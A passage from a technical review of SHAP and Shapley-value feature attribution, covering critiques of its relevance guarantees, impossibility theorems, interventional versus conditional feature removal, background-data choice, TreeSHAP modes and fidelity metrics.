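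Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, produce both errors in one prediction with a two-feature regression tree. It returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns 1.5 if x₂ is 1 and −0.5 if x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ settles the output, so only x₁ is relevant. Yet x₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 when it arrives first and lowers it by 1/4 when it arrives second, which leaves 0, while x₂ gets 1/4. (The paper treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same. That would equate 1.5 with 1 and make x₂ relevant too, so the example needs a smaller tolerance.)

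Huang and Marques-Silva measured how common such cases are by computing exact Shapley values for all 65,536 yes/no functions of four binary features, with 16 predictions for each function. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score for at least one prediction. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one at least once, and in 3.96%, a relevant feature gets 0 while an irrelevant one gets a non-zero score for the same prediction. Out of all 1,048,576 predictions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184, or about 10%, and a relevant feature gets 0 while an irrelevant one does not in about 0.5%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with outranking exist for every number of features from four up.

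The researchers also trained decision trees on six public datasets. Depending on the dataset, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of the predictions, although no relevant feature scored exactly 0. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that Shapley values do not correlate with the information from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that an inadequate ranking is enough to make Shapley values "unworthy of trust".

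### Is an irrelevant feature really irrelevant?

The dummy condition guarantees a score of 0 only to a feature that never changes the output for any input. The bank's rule does use savings for new applicants, so the condition doesn't prove the critics right. Huang and Marques-Silva cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. They take this to mean the prediction being explained, but the axiom supports the promise only for the model as a whole.

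A defender can go further and question the logical definition of relevance. In one case that Huang and Marques-Silva single out, the only irrelevant feature has a larger score, in absolute value, than every relevant one. We can again read the function as a rule for loans, with the first of its four features recording whether the applicant has a guarantor. The bank always approves applicants who have one. This applicant has none and is approved anyway because of the other three features. No irreducible guarantee of approval includes the lack of a guarantor, so the feature is irrelevant by the logical definition. Its Shapley value is −0.172, against 0.120 for each of the others.

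But the lack of a guarantor strongly affects how the model behaves here. Changing any one of the other three features would turn this approval into a rejection, whereas with a guarantor none of those changes would alter the outcome. The negative score correctly reflects that having no guarantor counts against the applicant. Abductive explanations omit this feature because they include only features that secure the actual outcome. Savings are similar because they can help an applicant but never secure a rejection. A bank that explained a rejection by listing features that lowered the score would not list savings. The ranking looks wrong in both cases partly because the critics rank by absolute size and ignore the sign.

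This reply does not cover the regression tree or the approved customer, whose score of 0 comes from two opposite effects cancelling out. In both cases the complaint still holds, at least for a reader who takes 0 to mean that a feature made no difference.

Other definitions of relevance give conflicting results. *Explainable AI needs formalization* defines a feature as relevant if it has a statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. By that definition, SHAP is wrong to credit suppressor variables, which have no such association. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and a model recovers the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. Then x₂ has no association with the signal, but the model uses it. The logical definition counts x₂ as relevant, because fixing x₁ alone does not fix the output. SHAP is right to credit x₂ if the goal is to be faithful to the model rather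 than to the world.

The logical definition has the advantage of being exact, and it identifies which facts about this applicant were enough for this decision. Expected outputs measure something different, and Huang and Marques-Silva have shown that users cannot infer from them which facts were enough.

### Corrected SHAP scores and their cost

Létoffé and colleagues no longer blame the Shapley value, so they keep its formula and change the value function, which they call the characteristic function. In their main proposal, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when adding it to a set of fixed features makes the output guaranteed. They prove that a feature's score is 0 if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

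In the regression tree, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the rejected customer, being a customer and having a bad record get 1/2 each, and savings get 0. For the approved one, the clean record gets 2/3, and being a customer and having savings get 1/6 each. The scores also don't depend on how the outputs are labeled, so they work for classes with no numerical order.

The corrected scores are hard to compute. Earlier researchers had found fast algorithms for computing the usual SHAP scores for a family of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for this family as a whole, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Huang and Marques-Silva had predicted this in 2023. Fast computation remains possible for a model written out as a complete table, but each added binary feature doubles the table's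 length.

A version that takes less computation, sSHAP, runs the existing SHAP software on a yes/no function that indicates whether the model's output is the same as in the explained case. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees with 16 or 24 possible inputs each. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, while sSHAP never did. They do not claim that sSHAP will always avoid this error, because Huang and Marques-Silva found the original errors in yes/no functions. For the bank's rule, sSHAP would give the rejected customer's savings a value of −1/8 instead of 1/8.

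The corrected scores also carry less information. They are never negative, and they add up to 1 instead of to the gap between the model's output and its average. A reader learns which features secured the decision, but not how far or in which direction each one moved a predicted probability of default. The corrected scores don't help with Kumar and colleagues' product either. Fixing x₁ at 10 does not guarantee an output of 1, and neither does fixing x₂ at 0.1. Only the two together have the value 1, so each again gets a half.

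### Guessing how the model responds

Many people use SHAP to find out what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help (researchers call this recourse). An auditor might want to know whether the output depends on a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP can be useless for both purposes.

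Kumar and colleagues had already given a one-feature example. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the contribution of x is 2. That person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change to x would lower the output. The contribution is exactly right as a comparison with the average, and the mistake can't come from an interaction between features because the model has only one.

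Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to every method that satisfies completeness, their term for local accuracy, and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's contribution is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The user must decide between two hypotheses about how the output varies as feature j moves within a distance δ of its actual value, with the other features held fixed. If feature j is income, for example, one hypothesis might be that the output rises with income and the other that it falls. The user sees only the contributions and may decide partly at random. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case probabilities over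 all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around its actual value, and some of the background data lie outside the interval that the user asks about. A single training example there can be enough.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and continue outside it as a continuous function made of two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not, and for them SHAP recovers the behaviour exactly.

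Under these assumptions, for any way of drawing a conclusion from the contributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a fair coin gets ½ for each, which already reaches this limit.

The proof works by building models that depend on one feature only. Local accuracy and linearity then force the contribution of that feature to equal the output at the explained input minus the average output over the background data. The average depends partly on what the model does far from the input, and a rich class leaves the model free to do anything there. Suppose the applicant earns 50,000 and the background data consist of people who earn 30,000 or 70,000, in equal numbers. Three models score income, given here in thousands:

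| Model | Score at 49 | Score at 50 | Score at 51 | Average of scores at 30 and 70 | Contribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 50 | 51 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 51 | 50 | 49 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 49 | 50 | 51 | 60 | −10 |

Models A and B respond to a raise in opposite ways but have the same explanation. A and C respond identically near the applicant, but their explanations have opposite signs. Any rule a user applies to a contribution of 10 leads to the same conclusion about A and B, so making the rule more accurate for one makes it less accurate for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build a pair like A and B for any two behaviours and any contribution value.

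The theorem covers only methods with the two properties, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) overstates the result when it cites it as showing that no attribution method satisfies intuitive demands across broad classes of models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient, the model's slope at the input, always detects sensitivity to a small enough change.

### How far the theorem reaches

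A defender will object that the theorem concerns the worst case, and that training may not produce models like A and B. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also criticizes the result for leaving readers without clear suggestions and for assuming complex functions with many linear pieces, though the functions in the proof need only two outside the interval. It gives its own impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual features.

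Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated the objection that their results concern only worst cases. They analysed the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, and found that the sign of the contribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. This calculation holds for background data centred on 0 and spread widely enough, but not for every background. In these models, the sign of the contribution predicts the sign of the slope better than a coin toss, but not reliably.

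They also ran experiments on trained neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test inputs. For each input, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded the outputs, and checked whether the contributions predicted the better direction or the more sensitive features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. These experiments used estimated Shapley values, and for images the software blocked out groups of pixels while the test changed one pixel at a time. The tabular results are therefore better evidence that what the theorem describes happens in practice.

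The other reply is that a SHAP value measures a feature's contribution to the gap between the score and the average, not a slope. A contribution of 10 for income means that this applicant's income accounts for 10 points of that gap, which is true of both A and B. Users can also choose background data to suit their question. If the only reference applicant earns 49,000, income contributes 1 in model A and −1 in model B, which are the right signs for a raise from 49,000 to 50,000. But this choice breaks the theorem's first assumption by restricting the comparison to the neighbourhood of interest, and with one feature it amounts to running the model twice and subtracting.

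Running the model is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Once users have defined their question, they can query the model directly. To learn whether a feature affects the output nearby, they try n random values of it in the neighbourhood and see whether the output moves. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and a change of at least ε counts as an effect, the test never raises a false alarm, and it catches a sensitive model with probability

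1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

For a change of 0.01 in the output, a neighbourhood of 0.05 and L = 1, the formula gives 92% after five queries. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

The interpretation that the theorem rules out appears in published research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion "had no effect" on the overall survival measure. That inference is unsafe because a feature can affect a model's output and still have a Shapley value of 0, as cough does in the variant of the sickness score.

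Only Kumar and colleagues attack the axioms, and they must reject more than additivity for their argument to succeed. Huang and Marques-Silva use counterexamples to attack the value function, as the 2025 repair confirms by leaving the Shapley formula unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues object to how people use the numbers, because the contributions can be correct shares of the gap between an output and an average without showing what happens when a feature changes.

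## The case that faithfulness depends on how a feature is removed

The Shapley formula takes the value function v as given, so two people can correctly compute different contributions for the same prediction of the same model, as happened with the two treatments of a missing symptom in the sickness score. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason to trust SHAP, because the theorem guarantees a single answer only after someone has chosen a value function, and it doesn't determine which one to choose. On this view, nobody can tell whether a SHAP explanation is faithful without knowing how features were removed to compute it.

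### Definition and algorithm in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with one value function and compute it with another. They start from a definition and simplify it twice. Write x_S for the values of the present features and X_R for the removed ones:

1. v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the definition. It fills in the removed features with values that occur together with the present ones.
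2. v(S) ≈ E[f(x_S, X_R)]. If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the rest, so the removed features can take values from any row of the data.
3. v(S) ≈ f(x_S, E[X_R]). If the model is also linear, it is enough to insert the average of each removed feature and run the model once.

SHAP can remove a feature conditionally or interventionally. Suppose a bank's model uses income and savings, and we remove the savings of an applicant with a low income. Conditional removal replaces the applicant's savings with those of other people on low incomes, while interventional removal uses the savings of anyone in the data.

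KernelSHAP uses the second rule. It takes rows from the training data, overwrites the present features in each with the applicant's values, and averages the model's outputs (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*). When features depend on each other, KernelSHAP therefore does not approach the quantity in the definition, however many coalitions it samples. *Causal SHAP* (2025) reports that the SHAP software's documentation describes the interventional expectation as an approximation of the conditional one.

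"Assuming independence" can mean drawing all the removed features together from one row of the data, which preserves the relationships among them, or drawing each from a separate row, which does not. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is x₁ · x₂, and both features are 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. The base value is 0.5 if the features are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately.

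### A model with a copied feature

The difference between the two kinds of removal is clearest when one feature duplicates another. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and both average 0. We want to explain the model's output of 1 for the input (1, 1).

| Features present | v with interventional removal | v with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
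| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. With interventional removal, x₁ adds 1 whether it arrives first or second, and x₂ always adds 0, so the contributions are (1, 0). With conditional removal, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so whichever feature arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0, which makes the contributions (0.5, 0.5).

The answer (1, 0) correctly describes the function, because its output depends only on x₁. In this data, though, either feature alone is enough to predict the output, so (0.5, 0.5) correctly describes how informative each one is.

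Other models give the same outputs on this data:

| Model | Interventional contributions | Conditional contributions |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The four models differ only on inputs where x₁ and x₂ disagree, and the data contain no such inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that two models that agree everywhere on the data have the same conditional Shapley values. They see this as an advantage because the models give the same output for every real case, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which features the model uses.

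### The case for interventional removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a binary version of the copy example to argue that conditional removal is a mistake. The copied feature, x₂, gets credit although the model f ignores it. They explain that the dummy condition still holds, but only for the value function v. Under conditional removal, v changes when x₂ joins the empty coalition, so the Shapley formula correctly gives x₂ a share, but an auditor wants the condition to hold for f.

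Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional value function by treating the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. A person's income may affect their savings, but someone using the bank's software can change the income field without changing the savings field. The interventional value function is the model's expected output when some fields are set to the applicant's values and the rest are drawn from their usual joint distribution. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this function, which Lundberg and Lee offered as an approximation, is the right target, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation better are misguided.

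Conditional removal gave credit to unused features on real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of the ten, yet conditional removal gave the other seven non-zero contributions.

They also found a practical problem with taking the conditional averages directly from the data. Suppose each of a patient's values is unique in the data, as often happens with precise measurements. Once any feature is present, the only matching row is the patient's own. The first feature added therefore gets the whole gap between the output and the average, so all features get equal contributions, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the contributions then depend on how close a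 value must be to count as a match.

Conditional contributions can even move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1, but the contribution of y falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 raises the expected output.

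Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace removed features with the values of a single reference input, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method that meets a longer list of conditions. One is that changing a feature's units does not affect its contribution. Another is that raising a feature never lowers its contribution if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. (Their paper also pointed out, five years before van Batenburg's thesis, that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to call symmetry redundant.)

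### The case for conditional removal

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to predict the model's output when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. Ignoring the dependence between the known and removed features makes the prediction worse, and Aas and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be badly wrong even for a linear model. They therefore keep KernelSHAP's regression but estimate the distribution of the removed features given the present ones. Their experiments measure how close each method comes to the conditional Shapley values, so they don't test whether those values are the right target.

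The more serious objection to interventional removal is that it runs the model on inputs that could not exist. Combining one person's age with another's records can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model never saw such a person in training, and nothing in training constrained its output for one. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". (Tests that remove features to check an explanation can suffer from it as well.)

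Frye and colleagues tested how much harm this does using data with 20 features, where the correct explanation was known. In 99% of the data points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five largest contributions. With interventional removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because interventional removal can mix a row of readings near 0 with a row of readings near 1, which creates new outliers. Conditional removal produced far fewer wrong explanations.

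This is good evidence that interventional SHAP can fail to show why a real input stands out. It is weaker evidence that the method is unfaithful to the model, because the model does flag the mixed rows as outliers. The contributions correctly average the model's responses, but over inputs the model would almost never receive.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. Averaged over the data, the first model's conditional Shapley values closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature and retraining. Conditional values therefore measure how well each feature predicts the outcome, which is largely a property of the data.

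People concerned with discrimination have used both kinds of removal. *Shapley Explanations*, an online review, describes a moving company whose model hires on gender alone. It notes that because gender correlates with lifting capacity, conditional removal would split the credit between them and make the model look less biased than it is. But a mortgage model that never reads an applicant's race may still use their postcode as a proxy. Interventional removal gives race no credit in that case, while conditional removal can reveal the connection. Researchers have also built models whose SHAP explanations hide a feature the models rely on.

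### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of removal depends on the question being asked. They argue that interventional values suit questions about a particular model, while conditional values suit questions about the process that produced the data.

A linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years illustrates the difference between interventional and conditional removal. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). With interventional removal, BMI gets no credit. With conditional removal, BMI gets credit because it correlates with features the model uses, and the contributions of the other features shrink. Under conditional removal, the explanation of a fixed model therefore depends on which unused features the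 analyst includes.

In a loan experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their contributions. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, in that order, and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because they measured risk in log odds, and logistic regression is linear on that scale. In a linear model, a feature's interventional contribution is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average.

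Their second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and zero weight to the rest. Ranking genes by conditional contributions recovered more of the 40, because a gene with zero weight still got credit through its correlation with the weighted one. This ranking is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next, but it is misleading as a description of the lasso, whose predictions don't depend on the zero-weight genes.

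Faithfulness concerns the model, so these examples favour interventional removal. Chen and colleagues recommend it for most uses of explanations. The choice is harder when someone cares only about how the model behaves on realistic cases. The four models in the copy example behave identically on every such case, so it matters little to that person which one the bank has deployed.

Neither kind of removal suits every question about change. *Shapley Explanations* distinguishes an applicant asking what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a higher income from one asking what would happen if they earned more, since the second applicant's savings might grow too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) handles the second question by setting a feature in the world and letting its effects follow. In the copy example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged and the attributions are (1, 0).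 If x₂ causes x₁, setting either one fixes the output and the attributions are (0.5, 0.5). This approach requires causal knowledge that can't be obtained from the model.

### Background data

Even after choosing interventional removal, the user must decide whose values replace the removed ones. Suppose a linear credit score rises by one point for every thousand of income, and the applicant earns 50,000. If the background data contain all applicants, with an average income of 40,000, income contributes +10. If they contain only approved applicants, with an average of 65,000, it contributes −15. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares the applicant with everyone who applied and the second with those who were approved. A rejected applicant probably wants the second comparison.

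Changing the background can also shift credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey explain the output of x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1). Against the reference (0, 0), each feature gets ½. Against (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this to limit an explanation to features that an applicant could change. For example, age gets no credit if the reference has the same age as the applicant.

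*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) chooses its background for a similar reason. It uses only records of harmless traffic, so each explanation describes how a suspicious record differs from harmless ones. With KernelSHAP, it also repairs each mixed record to satisfy a set of protocol checks before running the model. This avoids some of the impossible inputs without estimating a conditional distribution.

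*VARSHAP* (2025) treats the dependence on background data as a flaw. It compares two datasets that differ only in how one group of points behaves, and finds that the SHAP values of a point far from that group change considerably. As in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, the average depends partly on the model's outputs far from the point. This dependence is a flaw only if the user wants to know how the model behaves near that point.

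How much the background matters in practice depends on what about it changes. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a materials study, tried backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows with KernelSHAP and got very similar contributions and rankings. *RelShap* (2026) considers the choice negligible when the background has the same distribution as the training data, but not when it is heavily skewed. However, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) explained one sample from each of four time-series datasets with ten different backgrounds, and KernelSHAP's explanations varied more than those of any other method it compared.

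*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP is approximating. More computation can reduce the error from having too few rows, but it cannot remove the differences between explanations that come from using different populations.

### What SHAP tools compute

The standard SHAP software contains several tools, and they do not all estimate the same quantity. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, set out the differences. KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP both aim at interventional values. TreeSHAP, a fast exact algorithm for decision trees, has two modes:

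| Tool | How it handles removed features |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Values from the background data |
| DeepSHAP | Values from the background data, with an approximation of the Shapley values |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Values from the background data |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | At a split on a removed feature, follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training data |

The path-dependent mode does not in general compute the conditional expectation, although Ferrere and colleagues describe it that way. In the LSD experiment, Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's results roughly followed the interventional values, with extra credit for the most predictive feature. They attribute this to trees splitting on predictive features first.

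*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that path-dependent values can also differ between trees that compute the same function. In the copy example, suppose both features are −1 or 1, equally often, and both are 1 in the input being explained. One tree splits only on x₁. If x₁ is missing, TreeSHAP averages the two leaves and gets 0, so the contributions are (1, 0), as with interventional removal. A second tree splits on x₂ first and then on x₁ in each branch, but also returns x₁ for every input. If only x₂ = 1 is known, TreeSHAP follows a branch where every training row has x₁ = 1, and gets 1. The contributions are now (0.5, 0.5), although the function is the same. Ordinary training would not grow the second tree, because its later splits don't separate any training rows, but a smaller version of this effect can occur when the features are almost copies.

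Sources disagree about which mode users get by default. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* calls the path-dependent mode the most widely used in practice because it is fast, and Ferrere and colleagues describe it as the default when the user supplies no background data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) states that recent releases default to the interventional mode. If a study reports only that it used TreeSHAP, readers therefore can't be sure which mode produced its values or how to interpret them.

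Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, to show readers the assumptions behind a ranking. For SHAP, the two most important items are the value function and the reference data. *Protocol-Aware Auditing* also records which SHAP tool it used and its sampling and grouping settings. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a non-zero contribution means the model uses the feature or only that the feature correlates with one it uses.

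Analysts can also compute both kinds of values. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses interventional removal by default and checks separately what conditional removal would change. The check takes extra work because conditional values require estimates of how features depend on one another, a requirement that *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names as a disadvantage. The choice of removal method doesn't matter for a given prediction if the two sets of contributions agree. If they differ, analysts have to state which of the two questions the explanation answers.

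## Whether the additive explanation reproduces the original model

A test of SHAP's completeness on the original model compares the output that the explanation predicts for each coalition S with v(S), the value computed from the model. The two always match for the full and empty coalitions because SHAP's two constraints require it. These constraints do not guarantee a match for the coalitions in between, or for other inputs such as the next loan applicant. Published fidelity scores are based on different subsets of these cases, and some of the highest come from checks that SHAP is almost certain to pass.

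### Prediction errors for the sickness score

Let removing a symptom again mean that the patient does not have it, so that each coalition is a possible patient. For the patient with both symptoms, fever and cough contribute 1 each. The table compares that explanation with the actual scores and with two alternatives:

| Patient | Actual score | SHAP | Best additive formula | Formula with an interaction |
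|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fever only | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cough only | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total squared error | | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| R² | | −0.78 | 0.11 | 1 |

R² compares SHAP's total squared error, 32, with the error from always guessing the average score. The average is 3, and guessing it for all four patients gives a total squared error of 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18. SHAP's R² is therefore 1 − 32/18 = −0.78. The negative value means that guessing 3 every time would be more accurate than SHAP.

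Half of SHAP's error comes from additivity. An additive formula has to give fever the same effect whether or not the patient coughs, but the true effects are 5 and −3. The additive formula with the smallest squared error has a base value of 2 and contributions of 1 and 1, and its error is still 16.

The other half comes from SHAP's constraints. The best additive formula has the same contributions as SHAP and differs only in the base value. SHAP must use a base value of 0 because it has to match the model for the patient with no symptoms and for the patient with both. The best additive formula is off by 2 for each of those patients, including the one we set out to explain. SHAP's constraints are reasonable for a patient who wants her own score broken down, since parts that add up to 4 are of little use to her when her score is 2. But they make the formula less accurate overall for predicting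 other patients' scores.

With one extra term for the combination of fever and cough, the formula reproduces every score exactly. Fever and cough each add 5, and the extra term subtracts 8 when both are present.

Treating a removed symptom as unknown changes both the contributions and the test. With a base value of 3 and contributions of −0.5 each, the explanation predicts 2.5 when only the fever is known, while the expected score is 3.5. R² rises to −0.33, and the best additive formula reaches 0.33. But the expected score is an average, and no patient has a score of 3.5. When v averages over background data, an explanation that fits v well describes those averages well but may still predict individual patients badly. A model with one feature is the extreme case. It has only two coalitions, so SHAP fits both exactly, however much the output varies between inputs.

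### Fidelity scores that are high by construction

Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, trained models on two tasks and explained them with SHAP. One task was to detect faults in a power system from six current and voltage readings. The other was to predict the energy use of buildings from features such as size, age and type. They define the fidelity of SHAP as

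1 − MSE( f(x), φ₀ + Σ φᵢ(x) ) / Var( f(x) )

where MSE is the mean squared error over the test inputs and Var is the variance of the model's outputs. They also measure stability, which falls when a small change to the input changes the contributions a lot:

| Task | Model | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Neural network | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Fault detection | Random forest | 0.985 | 0.987 |
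| Building energy | Neural network | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Building energy | Random forest | 0.999 | 0.982 |

This formula compares each output with the sum of the contributions computed for that same input. Local accuracy makes the two equal, so a perfect score means little. If we explain each of the four patients in the sickness score example separately, a patient with only a fever gets 5 for fever and 0 for cough, and the four sums are 0, 5, 5 and 2, which match the model's outputs. Fidelity is therefore exactly 1, even though the explanation for the patient with both symptoms has an R² of −0.78. A program that divided each total among the features at random would also score 1.

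KernelSHAP's regression has to satisfy the constraint on the sum whichever coalitions it samples. Nanduri and colleagues reason that the regression is only an approximation, so fidelity measures how close the approximation is, and they attribute the forest's 0.985 to the difficulty of approximating an ensemble of trees. But that difficulty would show up in the other coalitions and not in the sum, so the shortfall more likely comes from some detail of the implementation.

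The stability score can at least be low. For the building network, it drops to 0.719 while fidelity stays at 0.998. A low stability score doesn't necessarily count against SHAP, because faithful contributions should change abruptly if the model's output does.

The same paper scores LIME by how well its linear model fits the original model on altered versions of the input. This does test prediction, so the two fidelity scores are not comparable. The pipeline then passes the scores, as measures of reliability, to a language model that writes explanations for people without technical training. Those readers have no way of knowing that SHAP's score was bound to be near 1.

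In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) divide quantitative tests into the same two kinds as Gilpin and colleagues. For methods that build a surrogate model, they define fidelity as the agreement between the two models' predictions on the surrogate's training instances. For SHAP, they trained a classifier on summed SHAP values.

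A classifier trained on SHAP explanations can match the original model's decisions by relearning its decision threshold from the sums of the contributions. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who score above 0.5, and the base value is 0.2. An applicant's contributions then add up to more than 0.3 exactly when the bank approves. A classifier that learns this cut-off reproduces every decision, even if the contributions assigned to individual features are all wrong. It also needs a new SHAP explanation for each applicant, which requires running the original model first.

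### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, ask whether one explanation supports predictions about other inputs. They propose two measures:

- Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also has the same prediction.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies has the same prediction, even if its own explanation is different.

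One example is a classifier that labels photographs by landscape. If it explains the label "savannah" by the presence of a zebra, consistency concerns the other photographs that it explains by a zebra. Sufficiency concerns every photograph that contains a zebra, including one that it explains by a baobab tree. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists the approach in an online catalogue as a way of measuring completeness.

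Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, meaning that two inputs with identical contributions always have the same output. This follows from local accuracy, because the contributions have the same sum and the base value is the same for all inputs. The result covers only pairs of inputs whose contributions are all identical, which are rare when contributions are decimal numbers.

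Inputs rarely share exactly the same SHAP explanation. On six datasets, with gradient-boosted trees as the models, SHAP's estimated consistency was between 0.00 and 0.03. The estimator gives a score of 0 to any explanation that occurs only once in the sample, so the low scores reflect how many explanations were unique and do not contradict the proof that SHAP is consistent. Rounding the SHAP values or keeping only their signs made more inputs share an explanation, which raised the scores. On the Adult dataset, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, one rounding setting raised consistency from 0.02 to 0.95, and keeping only the signs raised it to 0.68. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left the score at 0.00, and keeping only the signs gave 0.33.

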